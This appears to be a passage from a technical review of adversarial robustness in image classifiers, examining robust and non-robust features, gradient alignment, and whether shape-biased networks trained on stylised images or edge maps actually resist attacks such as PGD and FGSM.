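$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

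An attacker with an l∞ budget of 2η can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Each shift is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but all 10,000 move the average in the same direction. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Without attack, % correct | Under attack, % correct |
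|---|---|---|
| Sign of one weak feature | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95 | 95 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) at this budget, however it combines the features. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under one.

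The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class, so the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. The same disagreement occurs without an attack in the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two situations. To classify those 5% correctly, it must follow the weak features, which makes it wrong on the other 95% under attack. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore reduces robust accuracy by 19 points.

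More training data would not help, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible, is fragile on this task. Adversarial training does help. For a type of linear classifier called a support vector machine, the team proved that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives accuracy p in both cases. (The proof needs slightly stronger weak features, with η at least 0.04 when d is 10,000.)

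Linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier.

### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this idea to real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label, and its robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed change:

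$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,], \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 and a robust usefulness of 0.84. The average of the weak features, once scaled, has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95, so it is better than the strong feature for ordinary training but worse under attack.

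To test whether photographs contain both kinds of feature, the researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that it contained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until the network's second-last layer responded to it as it did to the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label, then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the set using a standard network.

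| Training images | Training | Unaltered, % correct | l2 attack of 0.25, % correct | l2 attack of 0.5, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images thus produced a fair amount of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

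In a second experiment, they gave each image a small perturbation that made a standard network choose another class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random. When each class was instead replaced by the next one in the list, it classified 43.7% correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. In that version the visible features consistently point to the wrong label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

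Other researchers have narrowed this conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one random-label experiment to faint robust features in the perturbations. Such features cannot explain the result with shifted classes, where they would mislead the network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes adversarial examples that rely on useful features from those that do not.

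### Contours and textures can each be robust or fragile

The definitions refer only to a feature's usefulness and the attacker's budget. Whether a feature is robust depends on how large it is compared with that budget, and both contours and textures can be large or small. Adversarial training would move a network from texture to shape if the strong feature were an object's contours and the weak ones its texture, but this correspondence is a further hypothesis.

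A texture can be robust to an l∞ perturbation that is large enough to reverse an object's contour. With a budget of 4/255, for example, an attacker can reduce a brightness difference of 150/255 between a zebra's light and dark stripes only to 142/255, so the stripes stay clear. But if a grey cat is just 6/255 brighter than the wall behind it, the attacker can reverse the contour by darkening the cat and brightening the wall by 4/255 each, which makes the cat 2/255 darker than the wall.

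The l2 and l∞ norms also don't depend on pixel position, so shuffling a perturbation's pixels leaves both unchanged. Erasing fine stripes therefore takes a perturbation of the same norm as erasing a smooth patch of the same area and contrast. If adversarial training favours coarse form, the reason must lie in the photographs or the network rather than in the limit on perturbation size.

Photographs do provide a reason, because their fine detail is usually faint. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, examined linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the high-frequency ones were less useful and less robust to l2 attacks. This supports the frequency account of adversarial training. However, coarse information includes colour and background as well as shape, and a background feature can help a classifier resist attack, as in the linear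 model of Moayeri and colleagues.

Non-robust features may not behave like ordinary texture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the 4.3% of ImageNet validation images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels correctly and a standard one does not. When they removed all detail above 50 cycles per image, the standard network got 31.8% of these images right. This suggests that fine detail had caused some of its errors, although its accuracy on these images started at zero and so could only rise.

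They then transplanted the fine detail of such images into other photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the altered photograph the donor's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. If texture alone had caused the original error, the wrong label should have carried over more often. The fine detail seems to mislead the network only when combined with the coarse structure of its own image, so a simple split between shape and texture does not describe the effect well.

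### Why a robust classifier's gradient resembles the image

Ilyas and colleagues also offer an explanation for perceptually aligned gradients, using two classes normally distributed around the means μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Their weights are then 1 and 20, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, although the class means differ mostly in the first.

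Robust training acts as if the variances were larger and more equal. The exact formula is complicated, but adding 1 to both variances illustrates the effect. The weights become 0.5 and about 0.2, and the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two means shrinks from 76 to 10 degrees. Moving along the gradient now makes an example of one class look more like the other. With more than two features, the theorem guarantees better alignment only for the worst-case choice of means.

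Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derived an even more direct link. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value in the image x by a weight, adds the results to get the score ⟨x, z⟩, and answers with the score's sign. To change the answer, a perturbation e must shift the score by more than |⟨x, z⟩| in the opposite direction. A perturbation of length r can shift it by at most r‖z‖, when it points along z or directly against it. The distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is therefore

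$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

Here θ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the input gradient of the score, so the same expression measures how well the gradient matches the image, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For a two-pixel image (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), distance and alignment are both 3. For weights (3, 4), which match the image exactly, both are 5, the largest value possible for this image.

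Adding a constant to the score is enough to make alignment and distance unequal. With weights (3, 4), the image's score is 25, so adding −25 puts the image on the boundary and reduces its distance to zero, while its alignment stays at 5.

Deep networks weaken the link in several ways:

- They contain many such constants, called biases.
- They compare many classes, so the distance depends on the difference between two scores' gradients, while a gradient map usually shows only one.
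- The gradient can change before the perturbed image reaches the boundary.

For a network built from piecewise linear functions, only an upper bound holds. The distance estimated from the gradient is at most the alignment plus error terms for the biases and for using one class's gradient. If those terms are small, a robust network must have aligned gradients, but the bound does not imply that a network with aligned gradients is robust.

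Etmann and colleagues tested the relation between gradient alignment and robustness on networks trained with different penalties on gradient size. Median alignment rose with median robustness among ResNet-50s on ImageNet. But within a single network, images with better-aligned gradients were not noticeably harder to attack. The relation did hold for individual images of handwritten digits, probably because the networks trained on them behave more like linear classifiers.

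The result is also not specific to shape. Shuffling the pixels of the image and the weights in the same way leaves the alignment unchanged, so a gradient can match an image through its texture as well as its outlines. Alignment also depends on how the pixel values are coded, for example on whether the average brightness has been subtracted.

### Directions that lead away from natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offer a more general account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Small changes along the manifold produce other natural-looking images, while changes at right angles to it add unnatural noise. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if such noise affects its output relatively little.

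For small random noise u, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. The output changes by about ∇f · u, so its average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If u_off is the part of the noise at right angles to the surface, and ∇_off f the corresponding part of the gradient, then as the noise shrinks

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

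Suppose the gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface of natural images and a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The ratio of the squared perpendicular component to the squared length of the whole gradient is then 16/25, or 0.64. Cutting the perpendicular component to 1 lowers the ratio to 1/10, and the gradient then points mostly towards other natural images.

Their next step concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose gradient for class i is

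$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

Each term on the right is a direction that makes the image more typical of some class, so each term lies along the surface, and so does their combination. Anything unrelated to the label cancels out, so the gradient contains only what distinguishes the classes. For example, if cats and dogs appear in the same rooms, the room contributes the same amount d to every term. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these contributions cancel, leaving d − d = 0.

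The optimal gradient includes more than shape. It contains fur if fur helps to tell cats from dogs, and water if ships usually appear on water.

The argument also requires defining the optimal classifier away from the surface, where natural images never occur. The team does this by adding a little noise to the data. Without a choice like this, accuracy on natural images does not determine how a classifier behaves on unnatural ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives an example in which many classifiers are Bayes-optimal and gradient descent can arrive at a fragile one.

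This need not conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' model, where the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile. The weak features in that model vary in every direction, so no direction leads off the manifold. Off-manifold robustness is also a ratio of two sensitivities, so a classifier with a good ratio can still be very sensitive to small changes along the manifold.

Adversarial training does not distinguish between directions along the surface and directions at right angles to it, but the team suggests that it will first remove sensitivity to changes at right angles. A classifier that ignores changes along the surface loses accuracy, because some of them alter the correct label, while ignoring changes at right angles does not reduce accuracy. The team does not prove that deep networks behave this way.

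Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 by four methods: PGD, noisy images, a penalty on gradient size and a penalty on output changes under noise. To estimate the surface at each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, with 128 dimensions instead of the original 3,072. As the strength of training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

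1. With weak robustness, they were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it.
2. With "Bayes-aligned" robustness, sensitivity off the surface had fallen well below sensitivity along it, accuracy was still good, and the gradients looked most like the reference directions from a diffusion model.
3. With excessive robustness, they also ignored changes along the surface, and both accuracy and gradient alignment fell.

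On 64-pixel ImageNet images, alignment again rose and then fell. In another test, each image contained a handwritten digit and a letter A that was irrelevant by design. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably. ImageNet backgrounds are rarely irrelevant in this way.

The dimension estimates in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* suggest a related geometric explanation. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class fill about 20 or fewer. A set that large comes close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because the sampling starts from random noise and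 stops once the network is confident. Samples from an easily fooled network therefore stay close to the noise and automatically spread over many dimensions.

### A shape-biased classifier that is easy to fool

All these accounts derive properties of features or gradients from robustness. None implies that a classifier that relies on shape is robust, and a small example shows that it need not be.

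Three numbers describe each image. The first, s, is +1 for the outline of a cat and −1 for that of an elephant. The second, t, is +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. The third, n, measures a faint pattern that none of the test images contains, so n is 0 for all of them. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.02. On cue-conflict images, where s and t have opposite signs, four simple classifiers behave as follows.

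| The answer is the sign of | Shape bias score, % | Can a change of 0.02 alter the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| s | 100 | No |
| s + 100n | 100 | Yes |
| t | 0 | No |
| t + 100n | 0 | Yes |

The second classifier follows shape on every cue-conflict image, and its shape accuracy is also 100%. Yet for a cat-shaped image, changing n from 0 to −0.02 lowers the total from 1 to −1, which changes the answer to "elephant". The third classifier always follows texture and resists every allowed attack. Any combination of shape bias and robustness is therefore logically possible.

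The same construction works with real pixels. The 1,200 cue-conflict images span at most 1,200 of the 150,528 dimensions of a full-size image, so some patterns v of length 1 satisfy ⟨x, v⟩ = 0 for all of them. Adding 100⟨x, v⟩ to the score s(x) = ±1 of a perfectly robust shape classifier therefore changes none of its answers on these images. But subtracting 0.02v from any cat-shaped image in the set now changes the answer to "elephant", provided the pixel values stay within their allowed range. This perturbation has an l2 norm of 0.02, compared with the usual budget of 3.

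Such a classifier would do badly on new photographs, where ⟨x, v⟩ is not zero. A practical version would need a suitable multiplier and a pattern that is nearly absent from natural images in general, such as a very fine checkerboard.

The example follows a recipe from Goh, who showed that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one gives a feature that is useful but fragile. For a linear feature with weights a, robust usefulness is

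$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the unscaled feature on the data, and for an l∞ attacker the numerator is again the sum of the absolute weights. If the outline always gives the right label, s + 100n has a usefulness of 1, a weight sum of 101 and a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 0.02, the attacker can reduce its usefulness by 0.02 × 101 / 1 = 2.02, so its robust usefulness is 1 − 2.02 = −1.02.

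The example also suggests why training on altered images might change a network's cues without making it robust. If n is zero in every training image, the loss does not depend on its weight, so ordinary training leaves that weight at its starting value, however large. Replacing textures changes how useful t is but does not push the weight on n toward zero. Adversarial training does, because the attacker can add the pattern to any image. Real networks are more complicated, so the robustness they gain from shape training has to be measured by attacking them.

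## Attacks on networks trained to use shape

Researchers have attacked networks trained on stylised images, networks given only edges as input, and networks trained with other methods that weaken texture. Most of these studies report some gain in robustness, but several used weak attacks or changed more than the network's use of shape.

### What a clean test needs

An experiment on whether shape use adds robustness should meet four conditions:

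- The training uses no adversarial examples, because these produce robustness on their own.
- Separate tests confirm that the network uses shape more than before, preferably tests of more than one kind.
- The networks are about equally accurate on unaltered images. A network that labels only 60% of these correctly cannot have a robust accuracy above 60%. If accuracies differ, the share of correct answers that survive the attack is a fairer measure.
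- The attack takes many steps, has a stated norm and budget, and follows gradients through every stage of the classifier. A gradient-free attack, such as the one in AutoAttack, helps to detect gradient masking.

Training for shape nearly always has side effects, such as more varied training images or softer labels, which might affect robustness whatever cue the network uses. A control network with the same side effects but no increase in shape use can help separate their influence from that of shape.

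### Stylised images and a very small attack

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, attacked three ResNet-50s trained without adversarial examples. One was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, one on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces each photograph's texture with that of a random painting, and one on both. The table's accuracy figures for unaltered images come from Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, who tested ResNet-50s with the same three kinds of training. The shape bias scores come from the earlier cue-conflict studies.

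| Training images | Shape bias score, % | Unaltered, % correct | Attack of 3/32, % correct | Attack of 3/16, % correct | Correct answers that survive, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 76.1 | 52.1 | 34.7 | 68, then 46 |
| Stylised | 81 | 60.2 | 39.6 | 25.5 | 66, then 42 |
| Both | 37 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 72, then 52 |

The most shape-biased network has the lowest accuracy under attack, mostly because it is less accurate on unaltered photographs. It also keeps a slightly smaller share of its correct answers under attack than the standard network does. The network trained on both kinds of image does best, with a gain of 4 to 6 points in that share.

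Utrera and colleagues conclude from the third network that training on ordinary and stylised images together makes a network less sensitive to attack. Greater use of shape explains this poorly. Training on stylised images alone raises the shape bias score by 59 points and mixed training by only 15, so if shape were the cause, the stylised-only network should have become even less sensitive than the mixed one. The variety of the mixed training set is at least as plausible a cause.

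The stylised-only network is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it never trained on ordinary photographs, and a network's decisions on unfamiliar images may be easier to change. Attacking each network on the kind of image it trained on would show how much this matters.

The attack's budget, 3/32, was also very small. Utrera and colleagues do not state the norm, but it is almost certainly l2. In l∞, 3/32 would be 24/255, six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, at which a standard network already has almost no accuracy. In l2, spreading 3/32 evenly over the image changes each pixel value by only about 0.06/255. The attack took three PGD steps, and more steps would probably have lowered all the accuracies.

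An adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstands much larger perturbations than the stylised-only network. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it kept about 62% of its correct answers under PGD at an l2 budget of 3. The stylised-only network kept 66% at the smaller budget, which is 1/32 as large.

The same paper also found that adversarial training helped networks classify stylised images, although training on stylised images alone did not help against attacks. Without any training on stylised images, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 11.4% of them correctly, and one adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 3 labelled 20.1% correctly. After further training of their last layers on stylised images, the two networks reached 36.1% and 64.2% respectively.

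### One pattern for every image

PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern δ that an attacker adds to every image, chosen to raise the total loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

Co and colleagues found universal patterns by taking gradient steps on successive batches of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their main perturbation budget was 10/255. A universal pattern can't lower accuracy more than the best separate perturbation for each image, so accuracy under this attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget.

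They tested the same three kinds of ResNet-50 and a fourth, trained on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of images each network gets wrong. The first row gives the errors without a pattern, for comparison, because the network trained only on stylised images already gets many unaltered photographs wrong.

| Pattern computed for | Ordinary, % wrong | Stylised, % wrong | Both, % wrong | Both, then ordinary, % wrong |
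|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9 | 39.8 | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary | 92.5 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 81.9 |
| Stylised | 56.5 | 92.4 | 69.9 | 57.2 |
| Both | 86.9 | 70.0 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Both, then ordinary | 85.4 | 49.3 | 66.3 | 88.2 |

When the attacker computes the pattern for the network under attack, all four networks misclassify about 90% of images. Co and colleagues conclude that shape-biased models "do not markedly improve adversarial robustness". The network trained further on ordinary photographs has the lowest error rate, 88.2%, and that training had made it texture-biased again.

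Stylised training changes which patterns are harmful. The pattern computed for the standard network raises that network's error rate by 69 points but the stylised-only network's by only 9. An attacker who has access only to a standard network would therefore find the stylised-only one much harder to fool. An attacker with full access to the stylised-only network can compute a different pattern that works just as well.

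For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the team also computed a pattern designed to make a network choose that class. Most of these patterns succeeded on about 50% to 70% of images. The network trained on both kinds of image resisted them slightly better than the other two, but the stylised-only network was not clearly more resistant than the standard one.

Because the harmful patterns differ, Co and colleagues combined the ordinary, stylised and mixed networks into an ensemble. When they averaged the networks' probabilities, the ensemble labelled 76.0% of unaltered images correctly and 20.4% under the most damaging pattern. With a majority vote, it scored 73.2% and 17.3%. The single networks scored 7.5% to 8.3% under their most damaging patterns.

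This comparison favours the ensemble because each single network was tested on a pattern computed for it, while the ensemble was tested only on patterns computed for individual networks. If the stylised-only network were likewise tested only on patterns made for other networks, its lowest accuracy would be 30.0%. An attacker could use the gradient of the averaged probabilities to compute a pattern for the whole ensemble, which would probably remove part of the gain.

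### A large gain against a one-step attack

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, report much larger gains. They combine the shape of one training photograph with the texture of another, and give the result a mixed label:

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

One training method uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and labels each picture as a mixture of the two. The weight on shape, γ, is set to 0.8, so a picture with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon is labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on these pictures alongside ordinary photographs.

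This method meets the accuracy condition well. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.4% to 76.9%. Its accuracy also rose from 7.4% to 17.4% on stylised images and from 23.8% to 28.4% on a set of sketches, which is independent evidence that it used shape more.

The weak point of the evaluation is its attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget. With a budget of 16/255, accuracy under FGSM rose from 17.1% to 27.4% for ResNet-50, from 23.1% to 34.4% for ResNet-101 and from 25.2% to 39.6% for ResNet-152.

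FGSM can fail on a network that has no robustness. The gradient describes how the loss changes very close to the image, but after a step of 16/255 the loss may be falling again. In another study, a standard ImageNet network still labelled 6.5% of images correctly under FGSM at 4/255, but none after ten PGD steps at the same budget. The standard ResNet-50's 17.1% is therefore not real robustness, and the debiased network's 27.4% may not be either.

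The comparison with other training methods also makes it doubtful that shape caused the gain. All the networks below are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Unaltered, % correct | Stylised, % correct | Under FGSM, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | 7.4 | 17.1 |
| Shape-texture debiased | 76.9 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 56.2 | 5.6 |
| CutMix and MoEx | 79.0 | 5.0 | 41.0 |
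| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 21.2 | 18.8 |

CutMix blends the pixels of two images, MoEx blends their internal features, and both blend the labels. The network trained with these methods is less accurate than the standard one on stylised images but has by far the highest accuracy under FGSM. The network trained only on stylised images is the most accurate on such images and the least accurate under attack. It keeps only 9% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 22% for the standard network, so its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain its poor result.

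The two methods with the largest gains both train on mixed labels, which may explain those gains. Li, Yu and colleagues combined a shape-biased and a texture-biased network, trained on the same kind of images but without mixed labels. The pair scored 16.3% on stylised images, almost as much as the debiased network, but only 20.4% under FGSM, where about two thirds of the gain disappeared. An ensemble differs from a single network in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the labels were responsible, but it makes shape alone an unlikely explanation.

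### Classifying edges instead of photographs

A more direct way to make a network use shape is to remove everything except the edges from its input images. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, put an edge detector in front of a classifier and trained the classifier on the detector's output, without adversarial examples.

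They compared three edge detectors. RCF is a neural network trained to find edges. Canny, a method from 1986, blurs the image, measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, thins the resulting lines, and keeps strong edges and the weaker ones connected to them. The team's own version, Robust Canny, also sets all small brightness changes to zero before thinning the lines.

The Canny edge detector makes attacks harder because it marks each pixel as edge or not edge. A very small change to the image usually leaves its output exactly the same, so the gradient is zero. This gradient masking has nothing to do with shape. Sun and colleagues dealt with it by using an attack from Athalye and colleagues that runs the real detector forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

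The table gives results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, at an l∞ budget of 25/255.

| Edge detector | Unaltered, % correct | FGSM, % correct | PGD, 10 steps, % correct | PGD, 40 steps, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Canny | 88.3 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Robust Canny | 87.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |

All three classifiers take only edges as input and have similar accuracy on unaltered images, yet their accuracy after 40 attack steps ranges from almost zero to 76.8%. Relying on edges is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust, because an attacker who can change what the edge detector finds can cause the classifier to misclassify the image. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed most of this difference, since the RCF network was still 50.1% accurate under that attack.

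Much of the robustness comes from Robust Canny's extra step, which ignores small differences in brightness and so discards many of the edges that an l∞ attacker could create or erase. As with the zebra's stripes and the grey cat, the contrast of an edge matters, not whether it belongs to a texture or an outline.

Sun and colleagues then compared Robust Canny with adversarial training. On the three photographic datasets in the second half of the table, Robust Canny removed too much information, so they added the output of a small three-layer neural network. Each cell lists accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy after 10 and 40 PGD steps.

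| Dataset and l∞ budget | Adversarial training, % correct | Edge-based network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 25/255 | 87.0 / 74.8 / 72.6 | 87.0 / 78.5 / 76.8 |
| CelebA (faces), 8/255 | 92.8 / 82.6 / 81.3 | 94.5 / 84.4 / 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76.5 / 45.8 / 44.2 | 79.2 / 45.3 / 33.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 48.1 / 23.7 / 22.3 | 48.2 / 24.5 / 19.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 55.5 / 30.5 / 30.2 | 64.1 / 31.2 / 22.7 |

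These are the strongest results in favour of shape. Standard networks have at most 0.5% accuracy after 40 attack steps, while the edge-based network keeps 22.7% on ImageNet. It also slightly outperforms adversarial training on clothing and faces, which have clear outlines.

However, the reported accuracies on natural photographs are probably too high. When the attack runs for 40 steps instead of 10, accuracy falls by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 9 on ImageNet, compared with less than 2 points for adversarial training on either dataset. The added steps were evidently still producing new errors, and more steps or a better approximation of the detector would probably produce others. Sun and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack, which was less effective than their main attack. That is evidence against severe gradient masking, but it doesn't show how much a longer gradient-based attack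 would have lowered accuracy.

The added neural network also makes the shape explanation less certain. On CIFAR-10, Robust Canny alone reaches 67.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 36.3% after 40 attack steps, while the small network alone reaches 87.1% and 0.8%. The small network improves accuracy on unaltered images but adds no robustness, and nothing prevents it from passing on texture. The edge maps also include stripes and other texture edges. A cue-conflict or silhouette test would show whether these classifiers use object shape.

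In a second design, a generative network repaints the edge map with colour and texture before classification. This raised accuracy after 40 steps from 33.1% to 37.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.8% to 84.6% on faces, but lowered it from 19.5% to 13.6% on Tiny ImageNet. The repainted texture depends on the extracted edges, so an attacker who changes the edges can also change the texture.

### Edge maps combined with adversarial training

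Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, also uses Canny edges, but his main method trains on adversarial examples. The network receives the photograph with an edge map as an extra input channel. Before classification, the method replaces any altered edge map with a new one computed from the attacked photograph.

On CIFAR-10, at an l∞ budget of 8/255 and with 40 PGD steps, adversarial training on photographs alone gave 45.0% accuracy, while the version with new edge maps gave 66.1%. Because both networks were adversarially trained, this shows at most that edges can improve adversarial training, not that they make a network robust without it.

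The 21-point gain also depends on an attack that doesn't match the defence. The same network scores only 15.5% when the attacker's altered edge map stays in place. Replacing it with a newly computed map raises this to 66.1%, because part of the attack went into altering the discarded map. A better attack would change only the photograph and take the new edge map into account. In a further test with a faster form of adversarial training and ten PGD steps, the gain was much smaller, from 38.1% to 41.6%.

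Borji also trained networks on edge maps without using adversarial examples. One of them labelled 49.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 25.9% on edge maps computed from photographs attacked with a budget of 8/255, and 25.3% when the budget was 32/255. The attack hardly improved when its budget quadrupled, so it probably missed many harmful changes. When the attacker could alter the edge map directly, accuracy fell to 7.1% at the smaller budget and to zero at the larger one.

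He recognised that Canny blocks gradients and tried two ways around this. A classifier using HED, a neural edge detector with usable gradients, failed completely under FGSM and five-step PGD attacks, much like Sun and colleagues' RCF network. He also trained a neural network to imitate Canny on handwritten digits. Attacks on the imitation worked, but the resulting images did not fool a classifier that used the real Canny detector. Sun and colleagues' attack provides stronger evidence. It combines the real detector with approximate gradients, and it cut their Canny-based network's accuracy by more than half.

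### Newer ways to raise shape use

None of the studies above used AutoAttack, and AutoAttack results for more recent shape-training methods are hard to find. The closest comparison is Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' edge-trained transformer, but their method constrains the gradients directly, so its robustness cannot be credited to shape use alone.

*Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) adds four trainable edge detectors to a convolutional network to combine edge features with texture features. The modified networks were more accurate than the originals under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the predicted label. Because the detectors are adjusted during training, they should be less prone to zero gradients than the Canny edge detector. Adding them also changes the network's structure, so a fair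 control would add the same number of adjustable filters without making them detect edges.

Other work raises the shape bias score without testing the networks against attacks. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) keep only the strongest responses in each channel of a layer and set the rest to zero. This raises the cue-conflict scores of already trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks without changing their weights. Training ResNet-18 with the same operation, on ten ImageNet classes at a time, raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points on stylised images and by about 2 on ordinary ones.

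The paper uses "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures and explicitly excludes resistance to adversarial attack. Its method would suit a controlled test of adversarial robustness because the two versions of a network can have identical weights. The attack would have to account for the responses set to zero, since no gradient passes through them.

The training method based on infant vision may be the best candidate for a clean test. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) begin training with blurred images that have little colour and contrast, then gradually increase sharpness, colour and contrast. On a set of 1.5 million images in 565 categories, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias score of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the new training gave 70% and 65.0%.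 This shape bias score is about as high as that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with no loss of accuracy. The tests use ordinary sharp images, so attacks reach the network without passing through a filter.

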